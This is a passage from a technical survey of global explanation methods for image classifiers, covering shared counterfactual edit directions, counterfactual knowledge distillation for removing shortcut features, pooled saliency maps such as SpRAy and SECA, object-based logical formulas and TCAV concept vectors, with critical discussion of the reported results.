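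## Shared edit directions: from one direction to a ranked dictionary

GIFT edits each image separately and must then find what the edits have in common. Another option is to make the same edit in every image, as StylEx does when it shifts one style coordinate. If a single direction, a fixed shift in a generator's latent code, changes the label of nearly every image, no pooling is needed.

### A direction learned from one photograph

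StylEx needs a generator trained together with the classifier, whereas *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses one trained separately and needs only the classifier's outputs. The generator is a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into two codes. The semantic code z, typically 512 numbers, holds most of what a person would describe. The other code is as large as the image and holds small details, such as earrings or the arrangement of individual hairs. An edit changes only z.

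For a photograph x, they look for an edited version x̃ that minimises a loss with the usual flip and closeness terms:

L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃)

Here f is the classifier's score for the current label, which flips when the score falls below zero, and s measures how different the two pictures look. Without access to the classifier's internals, Sobieski and Biecek can't follow its gradient, so they train a small network, the proxy, to imitate the loss:

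1. Encode one photograph.
2. Add random shifts to its semantic code and decode each result into a variant of the photograph.
3. Record the classifier's score for each variant and its distance from the original.
4. Train the proxy to predict these two numbers from the shifted code.

The proxy has a gradient that anyone can compute:

d_g = ∇_z ( p_f(z) + λ · p_s(z) )

where p_f and p_s are the proxy's two predictions. Moving the code against d_g, the g-direction, lowers the predicted loss fastest. Although the method starts from one photograph, it queries the classifier many times. The loss was already close to its minimum with about 1,000 variants and usually levelled off at around 8,000.

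The gradient gives only one direction, so the method gets more from the Hessian, the matrix of the proxy's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the photograph. Its eigenvectors are the h-directions, sorted by how strongly the loss curves along each. They are at right angles to one another in the code, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that they change different things in the picture.

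To apply a shared direction to a new image, the method tries 128 step sizes and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so the distance moved can vary from image to image.

### How many labels one direction flips

| Images | Decision | Flipped by one g-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Smile | 97.5% |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Age | 96.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Smile | 97.2% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Age | 96.0% |
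| Chest X-rays | Lung opacity | 91.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | 91.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Support devices | 89.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Collapsed lung tissue | 78.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Lung lesion | 74.7% |

The choice of source photograph makes little difference to these rates. Five photographs gave five g-directions for age, which flipped an average of 96.4 per cent of 128 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The h-directions usually flip fewer images. The best three for smiling flipped 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 per cent. But for collapsed lung tissue, one h-direction flipped 99.2 per cent, far more than the g-direction, so the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest at one image does not always flip the most images across the dataset.

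An image counts as flipped if at least one of 128 step sizes changes the classifier's prediction, which is a generous criterion. Running the same search along random directions would show how much of each flip rate depends on the direction. Searching over step sizes is not enough to flip every image, since the leading h-direction for lung lesions had a flip rate of only 55.2 per cent.

A high flip rate also doesn't guarantee that the edit means anything to a person. Sobieski and Biecek took an autoencoder trained only on faces and used it on photographs of objects. A single direction flipped 91 per cent of labels from "military uniform" to "pajama" and 88 per cent from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar". They take this as evidence that the method works even on unfamiliar images. But the autoencoder could not have learned what pyjamas look like from faces alone, so some of these flips may come from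 changes that nobody could name.

### Finding the part of the edit that mattered

An edit along a direction may change things the classifier ignores. To tell these apart from the changes that matter, Sobieski and Biecek adapt integrated gradients, a method for making heat maps. The original method blends a blank image into the photograph step by step and adds up how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel along the way. Their version replaces the blend with a series of edits along the direction, from the photograph x to a version x′ for which the classifier's output is about zero. As they can't compute the classifier's gradient, they use the differences between successive images x̃¹ to x̃ᵐ:

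Aᵢ = (1/(m−1)) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σₖ [f(x̃ᵏ⁺¹) − f(x̃ᵏ)] / [x̃ᵢᵏ⁺¹ − x̃ᵢᵏ]

The subscript i stands for one pixel. In one example, an edit that removed a smile also slightly altered a hair clip, the eyes and the nose. The heat map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and was almost blank elsewhere.

That is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the hair clip. All the pixels change at once, but the formula divides the entire change in the score by the change in each pixel. If two pixels change at a steady rate, the sums cancel and both get the same value, even if the classifier uses only one of them. Sobieski and Biecek show that their maps are more concise than a plain difference between the two pictures, but a concise map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

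### A rule without a name

A g-direction is already partly a global rule. It implies that moving the code of any face in that direction will change the classifier's label from "young" to "old". Sobieski and Biecek can test this prediction on images they did not use to find the direction.

Looking at the edits may not show which visual feature a direction represents, because the same direction can change different things in different faces. One age direction altered the skin and mouth of a woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek were surprised by the upper-lip change and suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with age. Directions from other source photographs flipped about as many labels but changed the eyes and chin in different ways. Several directions can therefore predict the classifier's behaviour almost equally well but lead to different descriptions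 of it.

### Why one direction mixes several features

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single direction will usually mix features. In CelebA, for example, blond hair often goes with being a woman and wearing heavy make-up. A classifier trained on these portraits to recognise blond hair may use all three. The most direct way to change its answer then alters hair, sex and make-up together. The paper's system, DiDAE, has a dictionary of many directions and edits along one at a time.

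Editing one feature at a time makes it harder to flip the classifier's label. In one test, hair colour matched sex in 98 per cent of the training portraits, and the classifier learned to use both. If DiDAE changes only the hair, the person's sex still counts towards the old label, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. DiDAE flipped the label for 58.9 per cent of the portraits, counting only flips that a separately trained copy of the classifier reproduced. Sobieski and Biecek's directions may flip so many labels partly because they mix features, though the two experiments used different classifiers.

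Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder that moves a fixed distance in one direction. They treated this baseline as typical of all such methods and did not run *Global Counterfactual Directions* itself. The baseline flipped no predictions on a synthetic dataset, but Sobieski and Biecek's method might have done much better because it searches for a suitable distance and also has h-directions. The objection to mixed directions is convincing, but the comparison doesn't show whether DiDAE or Sobieski and Biecek's method works better.

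### How DiDAE edits along a dictionary

DiDAE starts with a foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a large collection of images. The model, written Φ, converts an image x into a vector z, which for the widely used model CLIP has 768 numbers. Bender and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a diffusion decoder to turn its vectors back into images. A noise code taken from the original photograph preserves much of what the vector leaves out, such as pose and texture.

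The dictionary is a list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on. It describes each vector approximately as an average vector z̄ plus some amount of each direction:

z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

The coefficient c_k is the amount of direction k in the image. An edit replaces it with a new value c′_k:

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

The decoder then generates an image from z′. The new value is the coefficient's maximum or minimum over a set of validation images. This keeps each coefficient within its normal range, although its combination with the others may still be unusual.

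The directions can come from features that people have labelled, from the main ways the vectors vary, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many directions, only a few of which are active in any one image. The autoencoder's directions have no names, so people usually name them with other software.

To relate the dictionary to a classifier, DiDAE fits a distilled linear probe, a simple formula that imitates the classifier's score:

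P(z) = w·z + b

An edit along direction k changes the probe's score by (c′_k − c_k) · (w·v_k), so the step that would bring the score exactly to zero is

δ*_k = −P(z) / (w·v_k)

Suppose an image has a score of 2 and w·v_k is −0.5. The score reaches zero after a step of 4. If the coefficient is now 1 and its highest value in the validation images is 6, the largest possible step is 5, which brings the score to −0.5. Bender and colleagues call this a latent flip. If the highest value were 4, the largest step would be 3, and the ranking procedure would skip this direction for this image.

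An earlier workshop version, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), had no such limit. It moved each image as far as needed to reverse the probe's score. This always flips the probe, but if a direction barely affects the score, w·v_k is close to zero and the step becomes very large.

### What counts as a verified flip

A dictionary can contain thousands of directions, most of them irrelevant to any given classifier. To shorten the list, DiDAE fits the probe with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. Only directions with nonzero weights remain as candidates. When several directions are closely correlated, the lasso often keeps one and drops the rest, so a feature that the classifier uses may never be tested.

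DiDAE then tests the candidates on every image in the dataset:

1. Check whether the edit would flip the probe. If not, skip it.
2. Decode the edited vector into an image.
3. Run the real classifier on that image and check whether its label has changed.
4. Encode the image again and check whether coefficient k has moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes all four steps is a verified flip, and the final ranking orders the directions by their number of verified flips. The last two steps can change the order drastically. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second-most latent flips, 309, but only 4 verified flips. A direction for water jets had 444 latent flips and 92 verified flips.

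Like CaCE, this method provides evidence from the real classifier's response to a changed image. But the number of verified flips is a count rather than a rate, and it leaves out any images in which the same feature has the opposite effect. The re-encoding step is also lenient, because the intended coefficient can move in the right direction by any amount and the other coefficients may move too. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the intended coefficient moved, not that the coefficient corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

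### Freight cars and rail tracks

Their main example is a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions made for CLIP, although the classifier runs on a different foundation model, DINOv3. They had already trained a decoder for this kind of photograph, so to rank the directions they only had to fit the probe.

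People often explore a dictionary by looking at the directions that are most active in a set of images. Here that leads to direction 3697, named "trains". Since freight cars and passenger cars are both parts of trains, this direction does not help explain how the classifier distinguishes them.

Only four of the 6,144 directions had any verified flips. "Bin" ranked first, followed by rail tracks, with 40 flips, and then graffiti. The other direction was "travelling". An earlier study of ImageNet had identified graffiti as a misleading feature of freight cars, but Bender and colleagues say the tracks are a new finding.

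The edited pairs showed that several of the automatic names were wrong or too vague. The "bin" and "travelling" directions changed the body of the car, which should separate the two classes. The "tracks" direction produced a central view down a receding track, not just rails anywhere in the picture. Often no car was visible, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car".

A rule based on the name alone, "rail tracks lead to 'freight car'", would therefore be too broad. Even the narrower rule is uncertain, because an edit that leaves an empty track has also removed the passenger car. The classifier has only two labels, so it may output "freight car" because the passenger car is gone. Adding rails to a photograph without changing the car would test this. Bender and colleagues concede that the track edits often rearrange the whole scene. They also found that far fewer latent flips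 survived decoding on ImageNet than on faces, and suspect, without having tested it, that ImageNet scenes are too varied for one straight edit to stay realistic.

### Three shortcuts known in advance

In three other experiments, Bender and colleagues knew which misleading feature the ranking should reveal. One used synthetic pictures containing several three-digit numbers and a classifier trained to detect 128 in data where 713 usually appeared with it. The directions for these two numbers ranked highest in a dictionary of about 1,000, and no other direction had a verified flip.

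For a classifier of crocodiles and lizards, the misleading feature was the background. Changing one direction's coefficient within its normal range often couldn't flip the label, so the edits used pairs of directions, lowering one coefficient and raising the other. Two pairs that changed the animal ranked above three that changed the surroundings, for example from rocks to grass.

The fireboat classifier originally had an accuracy of at least 99.6 per cent. To introduce a shortcut, the researchers kept only training images of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The ranking put the water jet first. But they had selected the images using the dictionary's own water-jet direction, so they knew the dictionary contained the feature in exactly the right form. A shortcut that is spread over several directions, or missing from the dictionary, would be harder to find.

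### Repairing the classifier

If a rule correctly identifies a misleading feature, it should be possible to use it to improve the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, attempts this. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it as a way to detect and remove a classifier's reliance on such features with feedback from human experts. It works as follows:

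1. Make counterfactuals that flip the classifier's label.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class.
3. If it did not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged data.

Suppose an edit turns a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier then labels the image "not blond". The hair is the same, so the edited image goes into the training data as "blond". With enough such images, the classifier should learn to rely less on sex.

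In DiDAE, all edits along one direction are supposed to change the same feature, so the teacher can look at a sample and judge the whole direction as a rule instead of judging each image. For 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edits each, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 5,000. On a synthetic dataset this worked as well as judging each image, but on the blond-hair task it removed 21 per cent of the classifier's remaining error, compared with 33 per cent for image-by-image judgements. Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to directions that do not separate the features cleanly.

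### What a successful repair can confirm

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested CFKD on five datasets. They measured average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over four equally weighted groups of images, each class with and without the misleading feature. A classifier that relies on the feature does badly in the groups where its presence or absence suggests the wrong class. In the table, the best alternative is the highest score among five other methods, four of which received perfect group labels.

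| Task | Misleading feature | Before | Best alternative | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher in most of these experiments was a classifier trained on data without the artificial shortcut. Anyone with such a classifier could use it directly. But the method doesn't depend on having one, since a human teacher also produced a clear improvement on the task with the squares.

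The controls show that the teacher's judgements matter. When the teacher accepted or rejected edits at random on the squares task, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Adding pictures altered by a diffusion model, without a teacher, raised accuracy on that task by only about four points.

A failed repair, however, doesn't prove a rule wrong, because the outcome also depends on the counterfactual generator. Bender and colleagues repeated three of the tests with other generators. With ACE, which GIFT uses for faces, accuracy on the squares and tumours did not improve, even though the classifiers did rely on the background and the hospital. On smiles, ACE did almost as well as their usual method, at 79.4 per cent against 79.6.

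A successful repair also doesn't confirm every detail of a rule. CFKD helped even when the training data contained no planted shortcut, and Bender and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it also corrected unknown ones. An improvement is better evidence for a rule if it occurs in the images where the rule predicts it. After DiDAE repaired the fireboat classifier, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on images without a water jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on images with one. This fits the planted shortcut well, although the repair also covered two other directions marked as misleading.

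The freight-car repair is much less conclusive. One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. Bender and colleagues report this as a 21.6 per cent reduction in the remaining error, but the groups with tracks are very small. Among cars with tracks, the classifier mislabelled one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars before the repair. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that freight car would add 0.9 points and correcting that passenger car would add 1.5, both more than the whole improvement of 0.8 points. Tracks also seem to override the car itself only rarely in ordinary photographs, since 16 of the 17 passenger cars with tracks had the right label before the repair.

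The choice of directions to repair was also subjective. On both ImageNet tasks, the study's first author was the teacher who marked directions as misleading. The test would be fairer if it used independent teachers, repaired each direction separately, and included some directions that the classifier doesn't use. If repairing those unused directions improved accuracy just as much, the gain would come from the extra training images and wouldn't be evidence for the rule.

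## Global explanations built from saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel of a photograph a number for how much it contributed to the target classifier's output. The numbers form a heat map when drawn as colours over the photograph. Making a saliency map doesn't require a generator, because the photograph isn't edited. But like a counterfactual, a saliency map applies to only one image.

Researchers have pooled saliency maps by clustering them, and by having people name the highlighted regions and then running statistics on the names. In a closely related approach, researchers blur objects to find out which ones the classifier needs, then combine the results into a logical formula.

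### Dividing a score among the pixels

The oldest maps show the classifier's gradient, or how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output itself. It starts from the classifier's score for a class and passes that score back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron shares its portion, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it:

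R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j ) · R_j

Here z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel relevances add up to the score. Pixels with negative relevance counted against the class.

### A horse classifier that looked at the corner

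*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs in 20 categories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

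One of the two classifiers was a neural network, and its maps of horse photographs marked the horse and rider. The other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, recognised horses about as well, but for some photographs its maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply and the network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits provide the same kind of evidence as GIFT's interventions.

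They found the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a whole dataset. Their pooling method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, automates most of the search:

1. Compute an LRP map for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many well-separated groups there are.
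5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar maps. One common formula for the link between maps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² )

with the link set to zero unless the two maps are near neighbours. The links form a matrix S, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each map's links. The method then computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix. Each completely separate group of maps adds one eigenvalue of zero. Suppose two maps both mark the tag, two others both mark the horse, and the links are 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Real groups are never this separate, so the first few eigenvalues are small rather than zero,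 but a clear jump still suggests how many groups there are.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse images. The maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The maps in the remaining two marked the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably appears in two groups because the clustering compares where the relevance falls, and the tag's position varies with the shape of the photograph. The number of groups therefore may not match the number of features.

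SpRAy discovered that the neural network, which had looked sound, was using the borders of images to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of maps highlighted these borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the borders mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this pattern when they inspected individual maps for all 20 categories by eye, so the discovery is the best argument for pooling maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting the results of the spectral analysis in two dimensions, so that a person can look for clusters in larger collections.

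### A harder test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on nine classifiers, each relying on a known misleading feature. The classifiers covered the five tasks on which Bender and colleagues had tested CFKD, with four of the tasks in two versions. Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to sort the images by the misleading feature, for example by separating tissue samples from two hospitals. In all but one of the nine datasets, the smallest group had only eight of the 800 training images.

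SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine. It failed on both versions of the blond-hair task, one version of the tumour task and one of the smile task, though the study's text and results table differ on which smile version. In the blond-hair task, the misleading feature is the person's sex, which a classifier can pick up from a beard, the eyebrows, the chin or make-up. The maps therefore share no single region and don't form clear clusters.

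Even some of the successes took a lot of tuning. Delzer and Bender tried different layers of the network, different numbers of eigenvalues and four clustering algorithms, and explored the plots by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the misleading feature could have done the same. Errors in the groups can also affect later attempts to repair the classifier. One repair method raised average group accuracy on the follicle task from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent when it had the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's. But on one version of the squares task, the same method did better with SpRAy's groups. Delzer and Bender suspect that such swings come from validation sets with only two images in the smallest groups.

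Their test is stricter than the one in the horse classifier example, because repairing a classifier this way requires a correct label for nearly every image, while one odd cluster is enough to suggest a hypothesis.

### Naming what the maps highlight

Clustering saliency maps does not put into words what they highlight. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) had people supply the words before any pooling. Their system, SECA, computes saliency maps for a random sample of images. Annotators draw boxes around whatever the maps highlight and write down what each thing is and what it looks like, such as "hair" with "black" and "short". Software then corrects the spelling and merges words with similar meanings. The resulting table has a row for each image and a column for each word or pair of words, showing whether it came up in that image.

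Ordinary statistics can then relate the columns to the classifier's labels. SECA uses a chi-square test to discard words with no significant connection to the label, and ranks the rest by Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / n )

This is the form for two labels, where n is the number of images. V is 0 if the word and the label are unrelated and 1 if either one determines the other. Suppose the classifier labels 150 photographs "ambulance" and 150 "van", and the annotators wrote "light" for 90 of the ambulances and 30 of the vans. If the word and the label were unrelated, we would expect "light" for 60 of each. The chi-square value is 50, so V is √(50/300), or about 0.41.

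SECA also tests combinations, including absences such as "light and not stripe". To check the method, Balayn and colleagues stamped dates onto photographs of pedestrians, so that a classifier of men and women could rely on the stamps. When the women's photographs had white dates and the men's had yellow ones, "yellow" scored 0.94 and "white" 0.83. In a harder version, the women's photographs had either a date alone or a date with a time and a city, and the men's had a date with either a time or a city. Neither the time nor the city alone predicts the label. SECA's highest-ranked combination was "not city and not minute", with a V of 0.5. This combination covers only one of the two kinds of stamp on the women's photographs, so it couldn't have scored more than 0.58 if both kinds were equally common.

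SECA also found biases that were less artificial. One classifier distinguished lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands. For this classifier, "face" had a V of 0.65 and "grass" had a V of 0.58.

In these tests Balayn and colleagues did the annotation themselves, knowing which biases they had planted. They tried crowd workers separately, on the fish task. The workers' descriptions revealed the main biases, including water around the sharks and plates under the lobsters. But only 48 per cent of the concepts from these descriptions matched the researchers' own, and the workers found 61 per cent of the researchers' concepts. Much of the gap came from word choice, since the workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish".

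Balayn and colleagues found that about 300 annotated images were enough for stable results, and that 200 recovered at least 90 per cent of the concepts with a V above 0.2. They compared these results with those from a larger set of their own annotations, which is evidence that the results are stable but not that they are correct.

Like the correlation filter in GIFT, the statistics cannot distinguish something the classifier responds to from something that happens to lie beside it. In the test with cities and times, "coat" came out as significant, though its V was only 0.19. It was probably significant because the stamps lay across people's coats and coats were more common in the women's photographs.

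### Does the map follow the classifier?

All of this assumes that the maps reflect the classifier. Balayn and colleagues chose the SmoothGrad method partly because its maps depend on the classifier's weights. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods lack this property. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same, even though the network had lost what it learned in training.

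In 2023, Binder and colleagues, including several of SpRAy's developers, questioned this test. They argued that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the signal from the lower layers in place, so a good map can be expected to keep some resemblance to the original. They also showed that noisy, uninformative maps can pass easily. The test is still useful for spotting a method that mostly traces edges, but passing it doesn't show that a map is correct.

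Early user studies were discouraging as well. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people notice some features a classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers on new images. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) reported that saliency maps were poor at exposing a misleading feature the user didn't already suspect, especially a barely visible one such as a blurred background. People in both studies looked at maps one at a time. The aeroplane borders show that pooling maps can do better, although it can't correct an error that all the maps share.

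### From blurred objects to a formula

Vasu and colleagues think saliency maps depend too much on the viewer's interpretation to combine reliably, so they derive their formulas, such as the one for "Bedroom", by blurring objects instead. Like saliency maps, this method identifies which parts of a picture were enough for the label.

A set of objects is sufficient if it alone preserves at least 95 per cent of the classifier's score, and minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. For example, if a photograph scored 10 for "bedroom", a sufficient set would have to score at least 9.5 on its own.

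| Objects left sharp | Score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 8.9 | No |
| Wall | 3.0 | No |
| Lamp | 2.2 | No |
| Wall, lamp | 4.8 | No |
| Bed, wall | 9.6 | Yes |
| Bed, lamp | 9.7 | Yes |
| Bed, wall, lamp | 9.9 | Yes, but not minimal |

The explanation for this photograph is "(bed and wall) or (bed and lamp)". A formula of this shape, with "and" inside the brackets and "or" between them, is in disjunctive normal form, and each bracket is a clause. Suppose a second photograph has the single minimal set "bed, lamp", and a third has "wardrobe, curtain". Keeping just enough clauses to account for all three gives

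bedroom = (bed ∧ lamp) ∨ (wardrobe ∧ curtain)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If the classifier also labels a photograph with a bed and a window but no lamp "bedroom", no clause applies and coverage falls. If it labels a furniture shop with a bed and a lamp "shop", the first clause applies wrongly and precision falls. The formula can mention only objects that are present. A classifier that says "bedroom" unless it sees a bathtub would need a "not", which SECA's combinations allow and these formulas don't.

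The accuracy figures given earlier for the ordered list of clauses were for a vision transformer. For VGG-19, an older network, the list reproduced 74 per cent of the decisions on scenes and 50 per cent of those on object parts. When Vasu and colleagues removed every object that appeared in an image's minimal sets, VGG-19's score on scenes fell to an average of 11 per cent of its original value, and the transformer's fell to 31 per cent. The transformer evidently uses a good deal of information that the formulas leave out.

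Formulas for many classes soon become too long to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) adds a question-answering system to this framework. The system stores the explanations of individual images in a database, and a language model translates questions such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" into database queries. After training on 50,000 artificial examples of 24 kinds of question, a nine-billion-parameter model retrieved the right result for 95 per cent of new questions of the same kinds, compared with 74 per cent for a set of hand-written text patterns.

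Translation accuracy dropped to 35 per cent on questions with unfamiliar wording or structure. Nearly all the incorrect queries still ran, because the model tends to fall back on the closest familiar kind of question. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but it means a user may get a fluent answer to a different question. The accuracy figures measure only the translation into queries. Even when the translation is correct, an answer can be no more faithful to the classifier than the explanations in the database.

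### The colour of a car

A classifier might label photographs of parked cars "sports car" if the car is red and "family car" otherwise. A good saliency map would mark the bodywork of both a red hatchback and a blue coupé. Someone who looked through a hundred such maps would correctly conclude that the classifier relies on the car rather than the street, but would not learn that it relies on the car's color. A counterfactual edit that repaints the hatchback blue without changing its shape flips the label. In a pool of such edits, the recurring change would be the loss of red, which a system like GIFT could describe in a sentence.

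For one of Delzer and Bender's smile classifiers, every portrait had a watermark, which was bold in most smiling portraits and faint in most others. Saliency maps highlighted the watermark. A counterfactual made the watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which showed that the watermark's opacity mattered to the classifier.

Pooling saliency maps may reveal that a classifier relies on colour. SpRAy can compare relevance in the network's deeper layers, where features that overlap in the picture may be separate. In one example from Delzer and Bender, half the images of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clear clusters, one recognised by colour and the other by shape. A person still had to look at the images to see what the clusters meant.

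SECA would do better on the cars, because its annotators write down colours. If "red" appeared for every "sports car" and no "family car", it would have a V of 1, while "door" would appear equally often for both and score 0. But if 90 of 100 red cars in the sample also had a low roof, compared with 10 of 100 others, "low roof" would score 0.8, and the table alone couldn't show whether the classifier uses it too. Repainting the cars would answer this, provided the generator doesn't also lower the roof whenever it paints a car red. The formulas wouldn't help here, because their vocabulary consists of objects, and "car" would appear under both labels.

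### Where saliency maps have the advantage

When a classifier responds to an object or a place in the picture, a map showing the location is often enough, and maps take much less computation to make than counterfactuals. An LRP map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. To apply CFKD, Delzer and Bender first trained a diffusion model for the task and then made four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 counterfactuals for most of their datasets. CFKD was the most computationally demanding method they tested.

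The gap between counterfactuals and saliency maps widens with the number of classes, because each counterfactual involves two classes and each saliency map only one. The 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, for example, form 190 pairs.

Maps also describe decisions about real photographs. With an edited picture, the classifier may have reacted to a side effect of the editing, or the generator may have been unable to draw the feature that matters. For example, a generator might never change the blue borders around the aeroplanes, because they aren't part of what it has learned about aeroplanes. The maps marked these borders without anyone having to think of them first.

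People still have to name what the maps highlight. Balayn and colleagues' crowd workers took 28 minutes on average for ten images, and three workers did each set, so 300 images would take about 42 hours of work. If nobody needs a written rule for the whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues' approach to the horses may take less work. They used the maps to find a suspicious region and then changed that region by hand in a few photographs.

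## Global explanations built from concepts

A saliency map can mark the bodywork of a car without showing whether the classifier relies on its colour or its shape. Concept-based explanations cover such properties. A concept is anything a person can recognise and name, such as "red", "striped" or "has wheels". The methods look for concepts in the classifier's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for an image. The best-known methods use ordinary photographs instead of edited ones and give one result for a whole class.

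### A direction for "striped"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To measure how much stripes matter to a classifier of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then proceeds as follows:

1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
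2. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly along v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise.

The quantity in the third step is a directional derivative:

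S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h measures how each neuron affects that score.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
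| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the signs count, so photograph B contributes as much as A, although stripes affect B's class score a tenth as much.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so the neutral value is 0.5, not 0. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed this test.

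Passing the test means that a concept's score is stable, but the concept may still be unimportant. If 500 scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. The concept would pass easily, even though it would push barely more than half of the images towards the class.

### What TCAV found in known networks

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. As expected, red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to find that arms mattered for "dumbbell", which fits earlier work in which a picture of a dumbbell generated from a network included an arm holding it.

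A concept vector can capture features beyond the concept it is named for. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector had evidently picked up features of suits from the pictures of chief executives used to create it.

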